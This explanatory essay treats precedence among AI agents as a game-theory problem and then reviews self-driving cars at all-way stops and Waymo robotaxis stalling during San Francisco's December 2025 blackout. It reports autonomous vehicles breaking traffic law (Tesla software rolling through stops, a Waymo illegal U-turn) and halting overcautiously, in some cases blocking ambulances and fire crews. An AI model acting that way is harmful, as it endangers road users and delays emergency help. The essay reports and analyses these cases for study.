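# How AI Agents Should Yield and Take Precedence Among Peers

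## The crossing problem and the ways peers can solve it

Two vehicles on different roads reach a crossing at the same moment. There is no traffic light, and neither driver has authority over the other. The crossing has room for only one vehicle at a time, so they will crash if both go, and neither will get through if both wait. Each driver has to decide whether to go or wait while the other is making the same decision, and the right choice depends on what the other does.

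AI agents, programs that use a learned model to choose and carry out actions with little supervision, face this problem on the road and elsewhere. Many online services accept requests from other programs through an interface (an API) and limit how many they take per minute. If two agents each send a request when only one more is allowed, at least one request fails. Two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. The stakes vary widely, since a crash can kill someone and a refused request can usually be retried. But in all these cases a clash is worse than a short wait, and one agent has to go first.

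Agents that want the same resource are peers if none has authority over the others. Precedence is the order in which they use it. An agent yields when it could have tried to take the resource but lets a peer use it first.

### Written right of way and unwritten precedence

Traffic codes give one driver right of way over another, and a driver who ignores them risks a fine. But most rules of precedence have no law behind them. Crawford (2022) gives the examples of the best cinema seats, a patch of shade on a hot footpath and the chemist's attention. People have norms about who gets these, but nobody can sue over a breach. In *Spontaneous Order*, the economist Robert Sugden (1989) describes a fairly complete rule that existed only in the habits of a Yorkshire fishing village. The first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide could gather the driftwood there. Two stones on top of a pile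 marked it as taken, and the claim lapsed if the pile was still there two high tides later.

Even where a law exists, people may comply for another reason. Sugden (2005), in a book chapter also titled *Spontaneous Order*, points out that British drivers almost always keep left, although they often break the laws on seat belts, windscreen wipers and sounding a horn at night. The philosopher David Lewis's explanation, in *Convention*, is that a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the other side would drive there too, with or without police. Keeping left is a convention, a regular way of settling who goes where (or who goes first) that each party follows because it expects the others to.

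An agent that has to act among others can look up written rules, but it can learn unwritten ones only by watching what others do or by training on records of it. Written rules also don't cover every case. When four cars reach an all-way stop together, each has another on its right, so the rule of yielding to the car on the right doesn't determine who goes first.

### The game in numbers

In *Coordination*, another chapter of the same book, Sugden (2005) treats the crossroads as a game in which each driver either slows down or maintains speed. The best outcomes are those in which exactly one driver slows down and is slightly delayed. If both slow down, they still have to settle who goes first, which is worse for both. The worst outcome is that both maintain speed. The payoffs below keep that order, but the numbers are only illustrative. In each cell, the agent's payoff comes first and its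 peer's second.

| | Peer goes | Peer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| Agent waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game looks like the better-known game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. But a driver who swerves in chicken wishes the other had swerved too, while a driver who waits at a crossing wants the other to go.

Suppose nothing distinguishes the two agents, so that neither can work out whose turn it is. Each then goes with some probability *p*, independently of the other. Against such a peer, going pays −10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 − 12*p*. Waiting pays 1 when the peer goes and 0 when it does not, so *p* on average. If going paid more, both would always go and always crash; if waiting paid more, both would wait forever. The choices are stable only where the two are equal:

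2 − 12*p* = *p*, so *p* = 2/13, or about 15%.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both agents go, and collide, in (2/13)² of meetings, or 2.4%. Both wait in (11/13)², or 72%, and exactly one goes in the remaining 26%. Each agent's average payoff is only 2/13, about 0.15, which is hardly better than never moving.

The main trouble here is that nothing connects the two agents' choices, not that the agents are selfish. Two agents that cared only about their joint result, but still had to choose independently, would pick the *p* that maximises 3*p* − 13*p*². That *p* is 3/26, and it gives each of them 0.17.

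If both agents follow a rule such as "the vehicle on the right goes first", each is on the right about half the time over many meetings, so each averages 1.5, with no collisions or stand-offs. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because the agent due to wait would get −10 instead of 1, and the agent due to go would get 0 instead of 2. No arrangement can beat an average of 1.5 per agent, because the two payoffs add up to 3 when exactly one agent goes and to at most 0 otherwise.

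Peers can get from 0.15 towards 1.5 by using a visible difference between them, drawing lots repeatedly until their choices differ, or letting a third party decide.

### A visible tie-breaker

A tie-breaker is a difference between peers, such as arrival order or an assigned number, that decides who goes first. It is meant to make both sides expect the same outcome. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) called an option a focal point if it stands out enough for each person to expect the other to pick it. His best-known example is two people who have to meet in New York but cannot communicate beforehand. The American Economic Association recounts that many of his students chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon.

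Two people trying to meet want the same outcome, but at a crossing each would rather go first, so Schelling's games with conflicting interests are a closer match. In one, players A and B each name heads or tails. Matching on heads pays A $3 and B $2, matching on tails pays the reverse, and a mismatch pays nothing. Of the 22 people in A's position, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's, accepting the smaller prize. If everyone had held out for $3, every pair would have mismatched and earned nothing.

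Another of the games tests precedence directly. Three players hold the letters A, B and C, and each writes down all three in some order. They win only if the three lists match, in which case the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Nine of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's wrote ABC. The samples were small and informal, but the pattern is clear. Most of the players who stood to get less from alphabetical order still chose it, because no other order had much chance of a match.

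An option is obvious when it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Extra information can also spoil a focal point. When Schelling told two players their incomes and asked them to split a tax bill without talking, most split it in proportion to income. When he added family size, spending habits and other details, most went back to equal shares. An agent that weighs six considerations to decide who should go first may reason well, but its peer may find its choice impossible to predict.

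Lewis explains that focal points become conventions because a solution that has worked before is the obvious one to use next time. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, both got a busy line, and if neither did, the call was over. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. Lewis notes that it would have worked almost as well for the person called to ring back, or the older of the two, or whoever came first in the alphabet.

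Under his definition, a regularity is a convention in a group facing a recurring situation if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. He also requires that, in the conventional outcome, nobody wishes that any one person, themselves included, had acted differently. The crossing game meets this condition because the agent that waits is glad the other went, but Chicken does not, because the driver who swerved wishes the other had swerved too.

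Lewis observes that how sure an agent must be that its peer will keep to the convention depends on the payoffs. At the crossing, going is the better move only if the peer's chance of going is below 2/13, so even an agent with clear precedence needs to be about 85% confident that the other will wait. If the −10 were −1, which is nearer the loss from a refused API request, 50% confidence would be enough. A half-established convention can therefore work well enough in a request queue but be dangerous on a road.

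None of this requires the parties to reason about each other. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed animals contesting a resource worth *V*, where an injury does harm *D* and *D* is larger than *V*. If nothing distinguishes the animals, the stable outcome is for each to escalate with probability *V*/*D*, and some of them get hurt. If one animal found the resource and the other came later, "fight if you found it, retreat if you came late" is stable, because in a population that follows it, a mutant with any other strategy does worse. This holds even if the difference has no bearing on which animal is stronger or values the resource more. Maynard Smith and Parker concede that such a pure case probably never occurs in nature. They analyse it because, if a meaningless difference can settle a contest, a slight real one certainly can.

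The opposite rule, in which the finder retreats and the latecomer takes over, is just as stable. In this sense, an arbitrary tie-breaker can work as well as a just one. "Right goes first" and "left goes first" both give 1.5, and the payoffs don't reflect who deserves to go. A tie-breaker based on need, such as letting the more urgent task go first, improves on an arbitrary one only where needs differ and both peers can see the difference.

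### Drawing lots until someone moves

Sometimes there is no difference to use, or none that both sides can see. The agents can then keep drawing at random until exactly one of them goes. With the odds worked out above, some agent moves in 28% of rounds, so the pair needs three or four rounds on average. Of the meetings that end this way, one in twelve ends in a collision. (Agents that knew they would get another try would choose lower odds of going, which means fewer crashes and longer waits.)

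One crash in twelve is far too many at a crossing, but it is acceptable where a collision loses only a few milliseconds. This is why computers on a shared network link have long used randomised backoff, in which each waits a random time after a failed attempt before trying again. The method also needs the random draws to be independent, which is doubtful when the peers are identical copies of one language model.

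### An arbiter

An arbiter is a person, signal or program that assigns precedence, such as a traffic light or a scheduler in a data centre. The theory comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) sets out a version in which a chance device picks a combination of moves and suggests to each player its own move. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its suggestion while the others follow theirs.

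A light that gives each road green half the time meets the condition. When an agent faces red, its peer has green, so going would earn it −10 instead of 1. When it faces green, waiting would earn it 0 instead of 2. Each agent averages 1.5, as under a convention, and the light needs no power to punish anyone. Even if the light sometimes shows green to both roads, the same arithmetic as before shows that an agent facing green should still go, as long as this happens on fewer than 2 in 13 of its greens.

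In other games, an arbiter can do better than any public signal by telling each player only its own part. Aumann's example is a game of chicken in which each player gets 6 if both yield and nothing if both press on. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. Players who randomize independently average 4⅔ each, and a public coin toss over who yields gives them an average of 4½. Suppose instead that the arbiter chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, then tells each player only what to do. A player told to yield cannot tell whether the other was told the same. It averages 4 by obeying and 3½ by pressing on, so it obeys, and the overall average rises to 5. Private instructions cannot improve on a public signal at the crossing, because mutual waiting is a waste there and the public signal already achieves the maximum of 1.5.

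People obey arbiters fairly often, but not always. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews laboratory games in which subjects received recommendations of this kind. In a chicken game run by Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that were in their interest to follow and 53% of those that were not. Anbarci and colleagues found that compliance dropped as the recommended outcomes grew more unequal and as subjects lost less by disobeying. Peers may therefore be less likely to follow a schedule that favours some of them over others.

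An arbiter does not need official authority. In Schelling's example, a bystander steps into a jammed intersection and starts directing cars. Even the drivers he holds back longest obey, because they still get through sooner than they would have in the jam.

### Stable and unfair

The bystander, a light or a convention can favour some cars over others. Aumann's condition holds for any mixture of the two outcomes in which exactly one agent goes. A light that gives the main road green nine times in ten leaves its drivers with an average of 1.9 and those on the side road with 1.1, and nobody on the side road gains by running a red. In the extreme case, A always precedes B, so A gets 2 and B gets 1 every time. B still complies, because going out of turn in any given meeting would mean a crash, and even a return to independent guessing would cut its average from 1 to 0.15. Schelling remarks that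 the white line down the middle of a road could be well off centre before the drivers with less room would find it worth ignoring.

People can even come to see unfair conventions as morally binding. Lewis's account leaves this out, and Guala (2013) argues in *The normativity of Lewis conventions* that it therefore misses something important about real conventions. According to Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, a rule is likely to gain moral force if nearly everyone follows it and each person who follows it wants those he deals with to follow it too. Neither condition requires the rule to be fair, so "A before B" qualifies even though B always waits, because B still wants A to go promptly.

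The biologist Alan Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, replied to Maynard Smith and Parker that a tie-breaker fails if it makes the same individuals always lose contests over something they cannot do without. If only territory owners can breed, vacant territories are rare, and everybody respects ownership, then an animal without a territory has almost nothing to lose by fighting, which Grafen called the desperado effect. Giving precedence to the old avoids this because the young who give way will one day be old, whereas giving it to the young means an animal past its youth can expect to lose from then on. In the crossing game, B is willing to wait because it still gets 1 for crossing a little late. If B never gets to cross, and that is about as bad as a crash, it has no reason to stop.

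### Four ways to fail

Peers collide when they take the same resource at once and at least one of them fails. Recklessness is one cause, but two careful agents can also collide if they read the tie-breaker differently. Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights return when contestants have imperfect information about who holds which role. In a subtler example from Lewis, I called you yesterday, the line went dead and I called back. Today you called me and the line went dead again. "Do as we did yesterday" could mean that I call back or that the original caller does, so we may both dial. Similarly, two agents trained on different precedents could each be sure that it has right of way.

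In a deadlock, every peer waits for another and none proceeds. Independent guessing leads to deadlock 72% of the time, and two agents that always yield will deadlock every time. A vehicle that blocks a crossing or a job that never starts delays everyone behind it, so deadlock isn't a safe default, even though it does less damage per minute than a collision.

Starvation occurs when one peer is repeatedly passed over while others are served. It is harder to spot, because the resource is still being used and each meeting can look correct. A car on a side road that rightly yields to every car on a busy main road may wait an hour. The crossing game leaves this out, because it has only two players and assumes that the one who waits goes next.

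The last failure is that peers can exploit an agent that always yields. A peer that has noticed the habit can go every time and score 2 while the yielder scores 1. A peer that can make itself look unable to give way may not even need to notice the habit. Schelling's examples are the wife who ends an argument about where to have dinner by naming the place and hanging up, and the motorist who takes a right of way he does not deserve while carefully not looking at the policeman. An agent that yields to anyone who seems unable to stop rewards peers for seeming so, and the loss falls on its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Never yielding does not solve the problem, because two agents that never yield score −10 whenever they meet. An agent that yields only when a shared tie-breaker puts it second waits in about half its meetings, provided the tie-breaker does not always put it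 second.

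## Self-driving cars at all-way stops

At an all-way stop, every road into the junction has a stop sign, and each driver must stop and then work out whose turn it is. These junctions are common in American cities, and self-driving cars have to share them with human drivers. The situation closely resembles the crossing game, except that the traffic code provides a tie-breaker.

### The written rule and the one drivers use

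Under the written rule, cars go in the order they arrive, and if two arrive together, the car on the right goes first. Even deciding who arrived first takes judgement. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin ask what counts as arriving when cars stop at different distances from the line or keep rolling. They were social scientists at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, where the company was developing a self-driving car for cities. For the study, they filmed city junctions, interviewed people who used them, and travelled with drivers and pedestrians.

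Few drivers seem to think about who is on the right. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 50 New York City drivers what decides whether they yield. Order of arrival came up in 46 of the answers, which way the other car was turning in 36, and its speed in 30. Only four people mentioned yielding to the right. Most believed that a car going straight has precedence over a turning car, which is not the American rule for cars that meet at right angles.

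Suppose two cars arrive together at right angles, and the one on the right wants to turn left while the other is going straight. The New York driver's manual gives the right of way to the car on the right, but many New York drivers would give it to the car going straight. A self-driving car that follows the manual may therefore go when the other driver believes they have the right of way.

Drivers also sometimes go out of turn without anyone minding. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin call one way of doing this piggybacking. Suppose a red car has the first turn and a blue car the second, and the red car must cross in front of the blue one. While the blue car waits, a yellow car that arrived after it drives through alongside the red car. The blue car could not have moved then anyway, so it is delayed little or not at all. Pedestrians also piggyback when they follow others across, and a car can piggyback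 on a slower bicycle.

Nissan's engineers were eager to program this, because their software already tracked the order of arrival and could tell whether a path was clear. Most of the fieldwork's findings were harder to use. In one recording, two women step into the street, then stop and point while they work out where to go. The waiting driver sees that they aren't crossing and drives on. To do the same, a car's software would have to recognise that the women are together and are discussing their route.

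### Signalling by movement

When the order is in doubt, drivers show what they intend mainly by how they move the car. Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017) observed people at urban junctions for *Human-Vehicle Interfaces* and found that drivers make some of these movements as gestures, specifically to tell others something.

A driver who has stopped creeps forward to show that they are about to go and that others should wait. A driver who brakes well before the junction signals the opposite, showing the others that the way will be free while they still have time to use it. Strelau and Deml, in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, cite earlier German work in which drivers at an ambiguous T-junction relied mostly on speeding up and slowing down, and much less on the horn or hand signals.

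People also use their hands, though, particularly when a pedestrian is involved. In one of the Nissan recordings, a woman at a four-way stop holds her partner back and waves a driver on. The driver waves them on instead, and the couple cross. A car with nobody at the wheel can't wave or catch anyone's eye. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin helped design a substitute, a strip of lights along the front and sides to show what the car was about to do. Nissan put it on a concept car in 2015, but Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin doubted whether it would add much to what other drivers could already tell from the car's movement. They also remark that engineers programming a car's movement do not at first consider what it will communicate.

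Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues argue in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* that automated vehicles may need other signals besides movement where the right of way is unclear.

### Cars that stop, wait and start together

Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction at Stockholm University, has spent about a decade studying how self-driving cars handle these exchanges. The companies keep most of their test results private, so he and his colleagues turned to videos people had posted on YouTube. In *The Trouble with Autopilots*, Brown and Laurier (2017) used such footage to study how other drivers make sense of these cars. According to Vice, Brown collected 93 videos. Most showed Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and nine showed Google's self-driving cars. In one, a Google car at a four-way stop creeps forward to claim its turn, but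 so slightly that the other driver doesn't notice.

Brown, Mathias Broth and Vinkhuyzen, who had worked at Nissan, published another video study, *The Halting Problem*, in 2023. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, much of it filmed by enthusiasts in the back seat. They analyzed individual sequences in detail instead of counting events across the whole collection. Their main finding was that the cars had trouble telling when to yield and when someone was yielding to them.

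In one sequence, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. A driverless car slows down and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family finally starts to cross, the car starts too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The car yielded, but it didn't detect that the family had declined to go first, or that they later changed their minds.

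Brown reported in The Conversation in January 2024 that the cars most often responded to anything unusual by halting. Even a misplaced traffic cone, or a driver who was slow to enter the junction at a four-way stop, could make them halt.

Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) gives Brown's account of what goes wrong at four-way stops. The self-driving car stops, then takes a very long time to decide whether to go. When it moves, it sometimes starts at the same time as another car, so it stops again, and the other driver can no longer tell whether it is going. Brown says human drivers watch for slight movements in other cars, predict what comes next and react very quickly.

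In terms of the crossing game, the two cars are drawing lots and keep getting the same result. Human drivers usually break the tie when one car rolls forward slightly and the other driver sees it and holds back. A car that is slow to decide can lose this advantage. It leaves a gap open for so long that the other driver thinks it is meant for them, and it may then act on a judgement that was right a few seconds earlier.

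Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who works with Brown and films self-driving shuttle buses, adds that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so a vehicle that stops because it is uncertain still affects everyone around it. She argues that if people are making room, the vehicle should accelerate quickly.

These videos show that such failures happen and how they unfold in detail, but not how often they occur. People are more likely to upload a strange encounter than a dull one, and some of the footage is now nearly ten years old. Controlled tests could fill the gap, but *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) found that researchers who design software for driving among people mostly test it on simulated people. When studies do put human drivers in a simulator, the car they meet usually follows a fixed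 program and doesn't react to them.

### Responding, always yielding and never yielding

The study by Yang and colleagues is an exception. Its 50 participants drove through a virtual city using a headset, steering wheel and pedals. Each made 12 trips through a junction and met a self-driving car that had matched its speed to theirs so that both would arrive at about the same time. Both roads had yield signs, so neither driver was required to stop.

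The car behaved in one of three ways. The researchers had trained the responsive version on recordings of human drivers interacting. It slowed down while its model indicated that it shouldn't cross, kept checking, and went when the situation changed. The never-yield version drove straight through. The always-yield version slowed to a low, constant speed as it approached, then drove on once it reached the edge of the junction.

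Participants found the responsive car the least stressful and most relaxing. They rated it 0.90 points higher for relaxation than the never-yield car and 0.55 points higher than the always-yield car. Of the 34 people who commented on the never-yield car, 20 called it aggressive. But participants hesitated no more with it than with the responsive car, and they hesitated most with the always-yield car. One participant said the never-yield car was so determined to go that it was easy to know who should yield.

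The always-yield car crawled up to the junction, which between human drivers usually means that the car is about to go. One participant called it "pushy aggressive" for that reason, and another could not tell whether it would wait or slowly drive past. So the experiment is better evidence against unclear yielding than against yielding in general. A car that braked early and stopped well short of the junction might have caused less hesitation, but the researchers didn't test one.

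### When the rules give nobody priority

At an unmarked junction in Germany, drivers yield to traffic from the right, and a driver turning left also yields to oncoming traffic. At a T-junction, these rules can require each of three cars to yield to another, so that none has the right to go first. This happens when a car from the left is going straight on while a car from the right and a car from the stem of the T are both turning left. The car from the left must yield to the one from the stem, which is on its right. The car from the stem must yield to the one from the right. That car must yield to the one from the left, because its turn would cut across it. In an earlier study cited by Strelau and Deml, 9% of the encounters between vehicles during five hours of observation at one junction had this configuration.

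In their own experiment, published in 2026, Strelau and Deml showed 140 people videos of this situation from the driver's seat. The other two cars began braking 25 metres before the junction, and each video ended one second before all three came to a halt. The participants then estimated how likely they were to go first. A group of 33 also named the vehicle with the right of way, and 94% of their answers were wrong. They rarely chose "I don't know". The most common mistake was to give precedence to the car from the right, presumably because people applied one of the two rules and forgot the other. When all the participants later saw a diagram of the situation, only 16% recognised that nobody had priority.

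Such mistakes could cause a collision when they favour the person making them. Of the answers from people approaching from the right, 32% gave the right of way to their own car, and participants who made this mistake were also very likely to say that they would go first. But most people were cautious, and the average estimate of their own chance of going first was 21%. If three drivers each had a 21% chance of going, independently of the others, nobody would move in about half of meetings, and two or more would set off together in roughly one in nine. Real drivers do better because they watch each other, but the figures suggest that a stand-off is the more likely failure.

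A self-driving car could help by going first. Earlier German research found that drivers in this three-car situation feel more comfortable when somebody else goes first, although at a narrow passage with only two cars they prefer to go first. Strelau and Deml also warn that a car that stops to be safe may prevent the situation from resolving. But another driver may wrongly believe they have priority, so the car has to show its intention early and be ready to stop. The participants only reported what they thought they would do, and most were in their twenties, so we don't yet know how people would respond to such a car on the road.

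### Giving way when nobody can crash

Drivers give way partly because they fear a crash. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested what happens when technology removes that fear. The researchers recruited 300 people online and paired them. Each person steered a small robot car over the internet, using the view from its camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and a car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75% of its speed. Each pair played ten rounds. Players could earn up to $1.50 per round, but the amount fell to nothing over 30 seconds. The fair solution was to take turns giving way.

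In the main experiment, 120 pairs drove with one of four kinds of equipment. Some had only a warning when an obstacle was near. Others had automatic braking, which stopped the car once and left the rest to the driver, or automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment. The last group had both. Half the pairs could also send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which players were taking turns.

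| Equipment | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With only a warning and no messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds, and the cars crashed in 10.7%. With automatic braking, one driver gave way in 48.6% of rounds, apparently because slower cars gave people time to judge what the other would do. With automatic steering, one driver gave way in 4.7% of rounds.

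The payoffs explain why. Without assistance, driving straight ahead is risky because both players get nothing if neither gives way. With automatic steering, the car swerves late instead of crashing, and a late swerve leaves the player no worse off than an early one. Driving straight ahead is then never worse than giving way, and it is better whenever the other driver gives way first. Players saw this quickly, and without messages they held their course until the warning 97% of the time, compared with about 70% when they had to steer for themselves.

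Shirado and colleagues call this a collapse of reciprocity, but pairs with automatic steering earned more than any others, including those who took turns. The result for pairs with both systems is more worrying. The automatic stop and slowdown made driving straight ahead expensive, so these pairs would have earned the most by taking turns, but they still rarely did.

The habit also seemed to continue without automatic steering. In a separate test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it, and they did not give way significantly more often in the last five. With so few pairs and rounds, this is weak evidence of a lasting change, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that people used to protected driving will treat others as they did before once they lose that protection.

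### The case for assertive driving

Protection can also come from the other car. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball treats crossing the street as a game of chicken. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver risks that the driver is distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If self-driving cars always stop, that risk disappears, so pedestrians can walk out whenever they like and the cars will move slowly through busy streets. Millard-Ball thought this could be good for cities because it would favour walking. Brown made a similar point about drivers, as Vice reported. If a car always slows down to avoid a collision, others may learn to cut in front of it, which could make a collision more likely.

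The experiment with automatic steering supports the idea that people press ahead when doing so carries no risk. In the virtual-reality study, drivers who met the always-yield car hesitated instead of taking advantage, but all the cars looked the same and came in random order, so nobody could learn which ones would yield. Robotaxis are easy to recognise, and people in some cities meet them every day. One participant, a defensive driver who normally tried to yield, told Yang and colleagues about stand-offs with Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco, where car and driver "stared at each other" for up to 30 seconds. The participant usually ended up going first.

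Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has since changed how its cars drive. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) recalls that a Waymo used to let the other car go when both reached a stop sign at the same time. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, told Bindley that it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that it had needed to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, but did not mention people exploiting them.

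Excessive caution also delays passengers. One regular customer told Bindley that she used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown and that one had kept her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. By late 2025, she thought they got around at least as well as an Uber driver.

This is a good case for entering the junction promptly when it is the car's turn, and for making a clear first move when nobody has priority. The long waits in Brown's videos help nobody, and robotaxis stalled at dark traffic signals during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout. But the car can do both without taking somebody else's turn or driving through a stop sign.

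### Custom, law and safety

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, held that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries, and turned the feature off with a software update.

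Many human drivers also make rolling stops, probably under looser conditions than Tesla's. But custom is a weak defence here, because a car that rolls through a junction where it detects no peer isn't settling precedence with anyone. One purpose of stopping is to allow time to notice a cyclist or pedestrian whom the driver or the software has missed. A full stop also shows everyone else when the car arrived, and the order of arrival means little without that. A San Francisco resident who makes rolling stops herself told Bindley that she dislikes being stuck behind a Waymo that stops fully on an empty street, but doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. A friend of hers had reported seeing one roll through. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

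Piggybacking is easier to defend. It breaks the order of arrival, but it delays the car that was next by little or nothing, and the two cars that move together aren't competing for the same space. One of Bindley's examples of Waymo's new impatience is a car at a multilane four-way stop that set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. That looks very much like the practice Nissan's researchers had recommended as socially acceptable nine years earlier. Piggybacking could still be dangerous if the car alongside hides a pedestrian, and neither the fieldwork nor the newspaper story measured how often it leads to a crash.

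In other situations, traffic rules conflict. Ludwick's example is a delivery truck that blocks the lane on a road with a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now go around the truck as a human would. An illegal U-turn is harder to excuse. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo that had made one in front of them. They could not issue a ticket because state law did not then let them cite a car without a driver. Enforcement therefore restrained assertive robotaxis less than assertive human drivers.

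Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, and its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver. Those figures cover all kinds of driving in five cities, so they are weak evidence about safety at all-way stops or the effect of the newer, assertive style. Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday’s Headlines* (2026) is a small outside check. Streetsblog reporters followed several Waymo cars during tests in New York and found that the cars did not drive recklessly when driving themselves.

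More recently, in November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. At such a junction, the person's signals override the order of arrival, so a car that takes its turn may be disobeying a police officer.

Developers often train self-driving cars on records of human driving, although simulated drivers can also learn right of way by trial and error. Human records contain bad customs as well as good ones. When participants in the virtual-reality study reacted strongly against the never-yield car, Yang and colleagues asked whether its behaviour seemed familiar, and all but two of them recognised it from New York traffic. One participant, who reached the junction first and saw the car drive through anyway, gave it the highest rating for familiarity and reported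 being very stressed. A car trained on such traffic could learn both piggybacking and barging through, and could not determine from their frequency which one to copy.

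## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so across much of the city they had to work out who went first from order of arrival and each other's movements. Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the area, and some stood still at dark junctions while waiting for remote staff to answer.

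Most of the figures come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side, on behalf of the agency and the police, fire and emergency departments.

### The afternoon and evening

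Traffic signals had begun to fail by noon. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the car requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding and waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly. According to Waymo, this caused no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

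At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

City records show that Waymos blocked emergency crews. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it before more units could get in. At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent out an ambulance, but a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At another fire, the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked the street for a later one. Dispatchers had already sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid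 the area, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. The dispatch centre was also taking about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymos blocked vehicles of Muni, the city's public transport system, in at least seven incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes.

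Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspension stops new trips, but the cars still have to get off the street, and they may reach more dark traffic signals on the way.

### What the figures count

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

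The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that not all of these stops were related to dark signals, and some may have been caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 64 needed someone to fetch the car. City officials put that number at 63 or more. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

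According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. Most crossings therefore involved no long stop, but a single car stopped in the wrong place can delay an ambulance.

Neither Waymo nor the city has published how long the stops lasted, so a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count as one. The city can't see Waymo's detailed data because the company claims confidentiality, and the city's own records are incomplete. It counted 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but believes that staff busy with the emergency left many others unreported. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the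 effects of stranded cars from those of the blackout itself.

### One threshold and hundreds of cars

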